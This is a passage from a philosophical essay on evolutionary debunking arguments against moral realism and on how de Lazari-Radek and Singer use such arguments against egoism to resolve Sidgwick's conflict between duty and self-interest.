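Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and therefore rejects realism. On her view, what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, or on what those attitudes would be after reflection. Selection can then shape what is valuable for people by shaping what they value, so no coincidence is needed to explain why the two match.

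You can accept this kind of argument without knowing which moral beliefs are false. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, imagines someone who says there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the sea. You discover that he took the number from the American trade deficit for 2011. You still don't know how many fish there are, but you have no reason to trust his answer.

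The size of the coincidence depends on how many alternatives there were. Street counts every logically possible judgment, including the judgment that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Hopster (2019) argues that whether her challenge succeeds depends on which judgments we think people could have endorsed. He concludes that it can be a problem for particular realist views but not for realists in general. The bees make it hard to keep the range of alternatives very narrow, however, because it seems that intelligent creatures could have lived as hive bees do.

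### Joyce and the witches

Joyce's argument in *The Evolution of Morality* concerns moral concepts such as guilt and justice. He thinks selection gave people a "moral sense", the capacity to make moral judgments at all, because cooperation usually benefits people in the long run but the temptation to cheat is immediate. Someone who thinks of cheating as forbidden is less likely to give in. Psychology and social history then explain how people came to apply these concepts as they do.

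Joyce argues that this history is complete without moral facts. Historians can likewise explain why people believed in witches without supposing that there were any, and once they have, nobody has a reason to go on believing in them. Joyce concludes that we should be agnostic about whether there are moral truths and stop claiming to know any. Street's argument instead gives people a reason to change their view of what moral truths are.

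A realist can deny that Joyce's history is complete. People may hold some moral beliefs, such as the condemnation of slavery, partly because they have grasped the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only someone who has already given up on that possibility would accept the history as complete. The comparison with witches is still partly fair, because a believer in witches could also say that a history of that belief leaves out the real witches. Realists therefore need some positive reason to think that moral facts explain anything.

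### Did selection really do this?

Most philosophers who discuss these arguments take the evolutionary story for granted. Guy Kahane, for example, has written that it doesn't matter which evolutionary explanation is true, as long as some such explanation is likely to be. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* examines whether any such explanation is likely to be true, and casts doubt on both Joyce's and Street's hypotheses.

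Joyce relies partly on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children from about the age of three distinguish moral rules from conventions, treating moral rules as more serious and as binding whatever the authorities say. An evolved moral sense should appear everywhere and develop in much the same way, but later studies found considerable variation. Indians often treated rules about food and clothing as moral, while Americans treated them as conventional. Some studies found that children learn the distinction much later, even in their late teens. In another study, adults tended to think that the wrongness of whipping, and even of slavery, depends on what the authorities allow. Brain scans also show that moral judgment involves many regions, with no sign of a mechanism devoted to it.

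This is good evidence against a distinct moral sense. It damages Street's argument less, because she expects cultures to build different judgments on inherited tendencies. The claim that selection favored people who cared for their children and returned favors is much safer than the claim that it gave them a concept of moral wrongness. Even so, Shafer-Landau points out that nobody knows whether people hold such beliefs because they were adaptive. The claim that they do is an inference from present beliefs to a prehistoric cause.

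Debunkers can fall back on weaker premises. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that debunking requires only that biology constrain moral beliefs, not determine them, and that cultural evolution is unlikely to favor true moral beliefs either. Shafer-Landau reports the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane's suggestion that debunkers need only show that people would have had the same moral beliefs even if the moral truths had been very different. But the less an argument depends on evolution, the more it resembles traditional skepticism. Evolutionary biology was supposed to show that people are probably mistaken, which is a stronger claim than the skeptic's traditional one that they might be.

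### Third factors

Some realists accept that selection strongly influenced moral beliefs and that moral facts did not influence them. They argue that beliefs and facts can still match if something else connects them. For example, a falling barometer is a good guide to rain even though it doesn't cause rain, because low pressure causes both.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain how people could know normative truths. He assumes that survival and reproduction are good. Selection favors beliefs that promote them, so these beliefs will tend to be true, even though their truth did nothing to produce them. He calls this a "pre-established harmony". Erik Wielenberg uses a different third factor, the human mind, to connect moral beliefs to moral truths. Anyone who can believe that she has rights has the kind of mind that gives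 a creature rights, so her belief is true.

The obvious objection is that Enoch has no right to assume that survival is good, since selection would have produced this belief whether or not it was true. A philosopher among the bees could use the same method to assume that the success of the hive is good, note that selection favored beliefs that promote it, and conclude that it is probably right to kill her brothers. If the truth about killing brothers is the same for bees and humans, the method has led at least one of the two philosophers to a false conclusion.

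Enoch could reply that nobody can check all their moral beliefs without relying on some of them, just as nobody can check all their senses without using any. This reasonable reply makes his account useful to people who already trust most of their moral beliefs and wonder how these could be reliable. It helps people much less if Street has shaken that trust. People can explain how eyesight came to be reliable by pointing to the fires and predators that their ancestors had to see, but Enoch's explanation gives moral facts no such role. If he is right, people are lucky that what selection favored is also good, which makes it doubtful that they know it is good.

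### Can reflection correct for evolution?

William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, rejects Street's premise that selection has thoroughly influenced moral judgment. He compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Someone who has followed a proof that there is always a prime number between *n* and 2*n* will believe there is one between 5,000 and 10,000. The proof explains her belief, and nobody would look for an evolutionary cause. Similarly, she may believe that human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' dignity. If realism is true, those features make it wrong, and she believes it is wrong because she has recognized them.

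It is also hard to see how selection could explain moral beliefs such as the belief that people should impoverish themselves to help distant strangers, or that humanity should stop having children. FitzPatrick thinks intelligent bees would reflect too. The "buzzing philosophers among them" might ask whether they had good reason to do what evolution had disposed them to, and their conclusions might overlap significantly with ours.

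Street anticipated this reply. She agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but says that it works by testing some evaluative judgments against others. If selection has contaminated all of them, people are cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools. FitzPatrick answers that this assumes selection influenced moral judgment that thoroughly, which is the point in dispute. Street also doubts that an ability to recognize moral truths, which she thinks would be as specialized as the eye, could have arisen as a by-product of something else. FitzPatrick replies that it needn't be specialized, because people can use the same general reasoning they use in metaphysics, together with their capacity for thinking about what they ought to do.

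McKay tries to support Street without assuming that selection explains everything. A person needs some idea of what makes acts wrong before they can reflect on whether trafficking is wrong, and McKay thinks this idea ultimately comes from evolved dispositions. He compares the realist to a scientist whose assistants have given him bad data but tell him not to worry, because careful reflection will lead him to the right conclusions. FitzPatrick says people can learn about moral properties through emotional experience if they have the right training. McKay asks how anyone could know which training is right without relying on moral intuitions.

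One possible response is to find moral beliefs that selection did not influence and use them to check the rest. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes formal principles, such as that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Shafer-Landau objects that such principles are too thin to support any particular moral conclusion. He considers beliefs that seem to hinder reproduction, such as that we should be kind to small animals and care about distant peoples, but allows that selection may have produced these indirectly, for example if sympathy that evolved among companions spreads to others.

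How much reflection can help depends on how unreliable the initial moral judgments are. Suppose a bee feels both sympathy for her brother and a duty to kill him. Reflection can show her that the two conflict, but it can't show her which to give up unless some of her other judgments are sound. FitzPatrick can block Street's argument without proving that some of our judgments are sound, because Street has not proved that selection contaminated them all. But he has shown only that moral knowledge is compatible with evolution, so someone who was already unsure whether people have moral knowledge will still be unsure.

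### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Naturalists hold that moral facts are ordinary facts about the world, which makes it easier to see how knowing them could have helped our ancestors. Copp (2012), *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, holds that even the authority of moral facts is a natural feature of them. On his theory, moral truths depend on the code that would enable a society to meet its basic needs, such as stable cooperation, internal harmony and peace with its neighbors. Since selection favored people who followed norms that kept their groups together, their moral beliefs would tend to be roughly true.

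Street replied in 2008 that Copp's theory seems plausible to him because he has an evolved mind. If God had given people a separate list of moral truths, they could check their beliefs against it, but Copp is comparing evolved beliefs with a theory that appeals to evolved beliefs. Angra Mainyu, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Street also concluded that Copp's view is not the kind of realism her dilemma targets. Another problem is that Copp's theory seems to imply that bees really do have a duty to kill males if doing so helps their hive meet its needs.

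Sterelny and Fraser (2016), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, defend the similar but more modest view that moral facts are facts about what sustains or undermines cooperation. As societies became more complex, people could no longer settle every question about property or family duties as it arose, so they came to rely on shared expectations. Those who understood which practices made cooperation work did better. On this view, a moral principle is true if it belongs to a set of norms whose adoption would bring a group large and suitably shared benefits from cooperation.

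This answers Street's complaint that nobody can say why it would help to recognize moral truths, since it would clearly help to know what makes partners leave. But Sterelny and Fraser admit that moral thinking has had other uses, such as coordinating behavior and distinguishing one group from another, and that selection for those uses would not favor accuracy. They therefore compare morality to folk astronomy, because people used the stars successfully while believing many false things about them.

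The comparison, though attractive, doesn't explain why these facts should be called "moral". O'Connor's greens and yellows cooperate stably when yellows always take 7 and greens 3. Sterelny and Fraser can call this a poor arrangement because they require benefits to be suitably shared, but then they need to say which shares are suitable, and facts about stability alone don't determine this. It is also unclear what such facts imply about Carl, who has nothing to contribute.

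Vlerick accepts that evolution undermines traditional realism but thinks it leaves the justification of moral norms intact. Humans share an innate "moral compass", mainly empathy and a sense of fairness. Selection probably favored these traits within small groups, but they guide people's reasoning instead of triggering fixed reactions, so people could ask why they should treat outsiders differently. Vlerick thinks this explains why many people now give to famine victims who will never repay them, refuse to eat meat, and even spend money protecting animals that used to prey on humans.

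Vlerick compares moral claims with claims about color. Humans are justified in calling an apple red, even though creatures with different eyes might not see it as red. In the same way, he argues, it is objectively wrong among humans to kill a child for fun, whatever some other species might think. The intelligent bees would presumably be just as justified in killing their brothers, and he seems prepared to accept this.

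The harder problem for Vlerick is that humans also share a bias against outsiders, which he says evolved along with empathy. He thinks reason favors empathy because there is no principled difference between insiders and outsiders, but a person who cares about loyalty above all may think there is one. If Vlerick replies that loyalty should carry less weight than fairness, he is already making a moral judgment, and the fact that loyalty and fairness are both part of human nature doesn't support it.

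### Does a cooperative fact give anyone a reason?

Sterelny and Fraser describe moral thinking as "a version of prudence" and compare their view with Gauthier's. In their view, most people benefit from being moral most of the time, partly because the most reliable way to seem good is often to be good. They admit that members of an elite might prefer unfair arrangements, and that acting morally sometimes goes against a person's interests. They think people do it anyway because moral commitment is "ballistic", a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, meaning that people who have made the commitment don't decide again at each point whether to follow it.

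This explains why a person might comply but gives her no reason to. Gauthier's ten people would each be $5 better off if they all bought clean water, so a norm requiring everyone to buy would be a good candidate for a moral truth. A selfish person could know this and still see that buying would cost her $5 and bring her back $1. If she buys because she can't help feeling that she should, she follows the norm at a loss to herself. She is in the same position under Copp's theory, because what her society needs may not be what she needs.

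Clarke-Doane (2026), *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, turns this into a difficulty for realism in general. Timothy Williamson argued in 2025 that people know many mind-independent truths about what they ought to do. Clarke-Doane replies that even if this is right, knowing such a truth doesn't settle what to do. A believer in categorical reasons would reply that anyone who understands that she has a decisive reason has no further question to ask. That reply isn't available to someone who thinks moral facts are facts about cooperation, since a person clearly can understand those facts and still ask why they should matter to her.

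On Street's view, and on the subjectivism that attracts Carlsmith, people who would still care about others after reflection have reason to treat them well, but a consistent egoist does not. Learning about evolution need not change this. The debunking arguments therefore remove a reply to Gyges that realists had hoped to give, but people who already care about the king still have reason to treat him well.

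### Keeping morality as a fiction

If Joyce is right, we should give up our moral beliefs. According to Vlerick, Joyce thinks it can still be practically rational to follow moral norms, since breaking them may make people uncomfortable and get them into trouble, but that it is irrational to believe them. Joyce recommends keeping moral thinking on prudential grounds. This is a form of moral fictionalism, the view that people should keep talking and thinking in moral terms without believing any of it is true, much as a reader can be absorbed in a novel.

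The benefit comes from the same weakness that Joyce thinks morality evolved to overcome. In the repeated game described earlier, a cheat gains 2 immediately but loses an expected 18 if people find out. With a 15% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 2.7, so cheating leaves a cheat 0.7 worse off on average. But if Ann gives future losses only half their weight when she is tempted, the loss seems to be 1.35, so she cheats and regrets it. A habit of thinking that cheating is simply forbidden would leave her 0.7 better off on average.

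The same habit makes her pass up cheating when it is safe. With a 5% chance of discovery, cheating would gain her 1.1 on average. If she faces only these two kinds of temptation, the fiction benefits her overall when more than 11 in every 18 are of the riskier kind. She can't do better by dropping the fiction whenever an occasion looks safe enough, because she needs protection from her own judgment at such moments. So fictionalism is good advice for impulsive people in a society that usually catches cheats, but not for a patient knave who judges his risks well.

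A fiction also might not restrain anyone. Many debunkers think that moral judgments influence people because people take them to be true, and Ann may remind herself that cheating is forbidden only in the story. Sterelny and Fraser think that moral thinking, unlike religious belief, would keep its effect on behavior even if people understood what it evolved to do. But they are discussing people who learn where morality came from, while Joyce asks people to stop believing in it altogether.

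Joyce's advice to keep morality because it is prudent also assumes that his argument against morality does not undermine prudence. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* points out that people face short-term temptations that don't involve others, such as resting instead of storing food for the winter. If selection gave people moral beliefs to help them resist cheating, it could equally have given them the belief that they ought to provide for the winter. Joyce would then have as much reason to doubt that people should look after their future as to doubt that they should keep their promises, and he could no longer use prudence as a reason to keep morality.

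## Sidgwick's conflict of duty and interest: evolution against egoism

Debunking arguments are usually a threat to morality, but the example of storing food for the winter suggests that they can also undermine self-interest. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that these arguments undermine self-interest more than morality, and that this solves a problem Henry Sidgwick left unsolved on the last page of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

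Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he thought people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, counting their own happiness no more than anyone else's. He thought he could see this as clearly as an axiom of arithmetic. But he also agreed with the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler that it is ultimately reasonable to seek one's own happiness. Glaucon had asked whether there is any reason to be just when it isn't in one's interest. Sidgwick was sure that there is, but he thought there was an equally good reason to follow one's interest instead.

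Sidgwick knew how a utilitarian might try to argue someone out of egoism. If the egoist says that his happiness is good, and not just good for him, he has to admit that other people's happiness is good too. But the egoist can decline to make that first claim. In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he didn't see how anyone could prove that it shouldn't affect a person's ultimate aims.

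### A duty that costs a life

Sidgwick imagines a man whose duty to promote the general good requires him to give up his life or run an extreme risk of losing it. There may be one or two people he loves so much that his life would be worthless to him if he saved it at the cost of their happiness. But the people who need him may be strangers. Greater sympathy might not resolve the conflict between his duty and his interest, because people sympathize most with those closest to them. If doing his duty would also make his wife and children unhappy, his sympathy for them is a further reason not to do it.

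Less dramatic cases raise the same problem. Sidgwick thought selfishness was usually a great mistake, because selfish people are soon bored and miss the pleasure of helping those they love. But a few thoroughly selfish people seemed to him happier than most unselfish ones. Someone who spends his life on misery he can only partly relieve, or works alone for a goal he will never see achieved, may do his duty and be less happy for it. The law, public opinion and a guilty conscience narrow the gap between duty and interest but do not close it. Public opinion can even widen it, when duty requires someone to break a widely accepted rule.

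Sidgwick concluded that only a reward from outside ordinary human life could make duty and interest always coincide. God might provide it, or an impersonal law like the one Buddhists believe in. He looked for an intuition that such a reward exists and found only a strong hope. He also didn't think that needing an assumption was reason enough to believe it, though he left open how much weight the need should carry. Without the assumption, he wrote, the "Cosmos of Duty" is reduced to a chaos.

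### The case for keeping only benevolence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer presented their solution in a 2012 paper, *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, and developed it in their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*. Ahlenius (2020) sets out the argument in detail in *Moral Lessons from Psychology*. De Lazari-Radek and Singer grant Street that selection has left people with many unjustified moral beliefs, but they think it also gave people a general ability to reason, because reasoning solved practical problems. The useful parts of this ability came with the rest, so creatures who can reason well enough to survive can also learn advanced physics, which nobody needed for survival. They may also be able to recognize moral truths that do nothing for their survival.

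De Lazari-Radek and Singer then say that a moral intuition is as reliable as it can be when people who reflect on it carefully find it self-evident, other careful thinkers independently agree, and there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track the truth.

They argue that Sidgwick's impartial principle, that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, meets all three conditions. Sidgwick found it self-evident after long reflection. They find similar ideas in the Jewish and Christian versions of the Golden Rule, and in Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist thought. And we would not expect natural selection to favor people who make sacrifices for strangers.

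Egoism fails the last condition. People who put themselves first tend to survive and have children, so selection would make egoism seem right to them even if it were false. That leaves only impartial benevolence with a claim to be self-evident, so Sidgwick's conflict disappears and the man in his example has most reason to risk his life.

In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) call the argument persuasive but not decisive. Like Sidgwick, they use "ethics" for whatever people have most reason to do. This makes it true by definition that reason requires people to be ethical, so their real claim is that all reasons are impartial. One odd result is that someone who knowingly chooses the sorbet she likes less does something slightly wrong, because she brings less pleasure into the world.

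### Would selection have made people egoists?

Selection doesn't favor egoism either. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die to save his brother, but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers have a relatedness of one half, so two is the break-even point and selection would favor dying to save three. An egoist who didn't care about his brothers would not die to save them.

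Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (named after the 2012 paper), argues that egoism resists debunking at least as well as benevolence does, because evolution should produce people who favor themselves and their relatives, and neither the pure egoist nor the pure utilitarian is like that. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, goes further and argues that evolution is more likely to explain why most people reject egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good. He cites Frank to support the claim that egoists would have left fewer descendants in small communities, even if they tried to hide their egoism.

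Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant that evolution would not select for egoism as such, but reply that egoism is still much closer than benevolence to what evolution would select for. Looking after oneself usually increases fitness, since someone who saves his own life can still have children and help his relatives. Making a sacrifice for strangers who will never return the help usually reduces fitness. If the three drowning people are strangers, selection and egoism both favor letting them drown, and only benevolence favors saving them.

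That is true, but a belief can be closer to what selection favors without being explained by selection. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would do better to target a more modest belief, that people may give their own good priority over that of strangers. Kahane agrees that selection plausibly explains this belief, and it is enough to produce Sidgwick's conflict. But this belief is also much more widely held than egoism, and it supports parents who put their children first as much as it supports Gyges.

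Crisp also compares egoism with arithmetic. Evolution may explain why people can add, but that doesn't make anyone doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that adding incorrectly would not have helped anyone survive, while false moral beliefs could have helped as much as true ones. This is a good reply, but it depends on Street's account of moral belief, which realists such as FitzPatrick reject.

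### Could selection also explain benevolence?

If sympathy that evolved among companions can misfire and spread to strangers, as Shafer-Landau allows, the belief that everyone matters equally might be a by-product of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the rival explanation that people have grasped that pointless suffering is bad. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that people will come to care about strangers.

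Ahlenius suggests a more direct route. Selection could produce people who professed to value everyone equally, because others would think well of them, and who sincerely believed it while continuing to favor themselves. It would hardly produce people who treated strangers as well as their own children. But he notes that in recent experiments, people trusted those who reasoned like utilitarians less than those who followed moral rules, so professing utilitarianism may not have been a good way to win friends.

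He also suggests that thinking impartially may have been easy when people knew only a few others. "Everyone" then meant the members of a small group, and benevolence toward all of them required far less sacrifice than it does now that people can help strangers on other continents. This would explain how people came to find the principle attractive before it became so demanding.

Singer has long argued that moral concern expands when people who care about their own group ask what makes its members more important than outsiders and find no good answer. Ahlenius thinks this account partly vindicates de Lazari-Radek and Singer, because it needs only some initial sympathy and a general ability to reason. But if the initial sympathy comes from selection, reason has only made an evolved attitude more consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be false.

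The agreement among traditions is weaker evidence than it seems. Crisp points out that many of these traditions base duties on roles or reciprocity, which is very different from counting everyone equally. An egoist could add that the traditions generally approve of some self-love. Ahlenius notes that contemporary moral philosophers, who are surely careful thinkers, disagree about utilitarianism. If it were self-evident, they should be converging on it.

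### From equal value to equal concern

Sidgwick's principle also implies less than it seems to. Ahlenius separates the claim that two people's equal happiness has equal value, viewed impartially, from the claim that each person must promote everyone's happiness impartially. Almost anyone can accept the claim about value, including an egoist, who need not think that his own happiness is worth more from an impartial view. Philosophers disagree about the claim about duty, which doesn't follow from the claim about value. Sidgwick's egoist relied on much the same gap. So the claim about value, which best meets the test of self-evidence, doesn't require the man in Sidgwick's example to risk his life. The claim about duty does, but it is much less evident.

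Parfit tried to close the gap by comparing people with times. It is irrational to care less about a future pain just because it is in the future, and he argued that it may be equally arbitrary to care less about a pain just because it is someone else's. Ahlenius replies that we can remind a person who neglects his future that the pain will still be his, which we can't say of a stranger's pain. Parfit came to think his argument had some force but was not decisive.

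He and Crisp preferred a view that Sidgwick had overlooked. Self-interest and benevolence might both provide reasons that aren't always decisive, so that people sometimes have more reason to help others and sometimes more reason to help themselves. In one of Parfit's examples, you can save either yourself or a stranger from a shipwreck, and the stranger would live longer. Suppose you have 30 years left and the stranger has 35. Saving yourself makes the outcome only five years worse, but you would lose 30 years of life by saving the stranger, so Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself even if doing so is wrong.

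Singer and de Lazari-Radek object that this comparison already assumes your standpoint. From an impartial standpoint, the stranger's reason to want to be saved is stronger than yours, because 35 is more than 30. Parfit pointed out that the partial standpoint is also your actual standpoint, which makes it harder to say that you should ignore it. They answer that the only support for your standpoint is an intuition that evolution explains. This reply depends on the debunking argument, so any weakness in that argument also weakens the reply.

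### Whether pain is bad

Kahane's main objection is that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's debunking argument also threatens beliefs they want to keep. The principle of benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. Utilitarians like Singer say it is pleasure and the absence of pain. But evolution explains the belief that pain is bad better than it explains almost any other belief about value. As Street observes, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants.

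If evolutionary explanations undermine belief in egoism, they should undermine this belief too. An impartial observer in the alley would then know that the homeless man's good matters as much as his attacker's, but would have no reason to think that being beaten is bad for him. Kahane says that Sidgwick's Cosmos of Duty would then escape chaos only by being "utterly empty". Some theories of the good life might survive, such as one that values only ascetic contemplation, but utilitarians are unlikely to welcome them.

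Each way of defending the claim that pain is bad seems to support partiality as well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but Sidgwick thought that reason independently confirmed egoism. They could assume that pain is bad, as Enoch assumes that survival is good, but then parents could assume that they should put their children first. They could give up moral realism, as Street does, but then the debunking argument no longer undermines egoism either. Singer once told Kahane that he would be inclined to give up realism if he could not answer Street.

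In the 2012 paper, de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, this shows only that the explanation favors none of them over the others. Kahane compares people who disagree about well-being to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they all admire him because they were brainwashed, they should stop thinking that he is great, not go back to their disagreement. Kahane's conclusion seems right if evolution has produced every belief about well-being in a way unrelated to whether the belief is true.

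According to Ahlenius, François Jaquet defended de Lazari-Radek and Singer in 2018 by suggesting that what is good for people might depend on their own attitudes, such as their desires. If so, there would be no independent truth for selection to mislead people about. This would save benevolence, but Singer can't easily accept it because he no longer bases utilitarianism on people's preferences. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) explains that working with de Lazari-Radek persuaded him that pleasure is what matters. He leaves it to younger philosophers to answer his critics.

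A better reply may be that people can know pain is bad by feeling it, without needing a theory. This is also the simplest support for egoism, since a person feels only their own pain. But even if feeling pain shows a person that they have reason to avoid it, it doesn't show that they have no reason to spare others. Utilitarians and egoists agree that a person's own pain matters, but disagree about whether it matters more than a stranger's to what that person should do, and feeling the pain can't settle this. So if introspection reveals that pain is bad, it supports benevolence as much as egoism, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer could still debunk the belief that one's own pain has priority. Kahane doubts that introspection reveals this. People can tell that they are in pain and what it is like, but he finds it unclear what it would mean to perceive an objective badness as well.

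### Egoism without a self

Crisp used to defend a version of Sidgwick's conflict, but he now doubts that self-interest is rational, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. He imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings waste value for no reason and another where they are entirely unselfish, giving no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves. He finds it easier to doubt that the wasteful beings are rational than that the unselfish ones are.

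He also thinks egoism depends more than utilitarianism does on what a person is. A Buddhist view now seems more plausible to him than it once did: there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self that has them. If that view is right, it is hard to make sense of something being good for a person over a lifetime, but happy moments can still be better than unhappy ones.

This would weaken the basis of egoism, but it would not restore a reason to be moral. Crisp thinks that if there are no selves, there may be no actions or reasons, only events that are better or worse. The man in Sidgwick's example could learn that it would be better if he saved the strangers, but not that he has a reason to save them. Crisp also holds that philosophers should suspend judgment when they disagree with others as competent as themselves, a principle that would also apply to his own doubts about egoism.

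### Leaving self-interest out

Gauthier takes self-interest as the standard of rational action and tries to show that it gives people reason to be moral. De Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that a person's own interests should count for more than other people's in deciding what that person should do. If giving up 10 of her 100 to care for Carl would do him more good than it would do her, they say Ann has decisive reason to do it, although he has nothing to offer her. They would also condemn the assault in the alley because of what it does to the homeless man, however well the attacker lies. Their morality protects far more people than Gauthier's, but it can also require a man to die for strangers, which Gauthier's would hardly ever do.

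It is also harder to justify to an egoist. De Lazari-Radek and Singer debunk the belief that people have an objective reason to put themselves first. Someone who is selfish in the instrumental sense chooses the best way to get what he wants and need not hold this belief, so the evolutionary argument need not affect him. Even if he accepts the impartial principle, he may not care about it. Sidgwick expected this, since he thought that many people have only a feeble wish to do what is reasonable for its own sake. He observed that utilitarians had usually relied instead on the pleasures and pains that would follow from obeying or breaking their rules.
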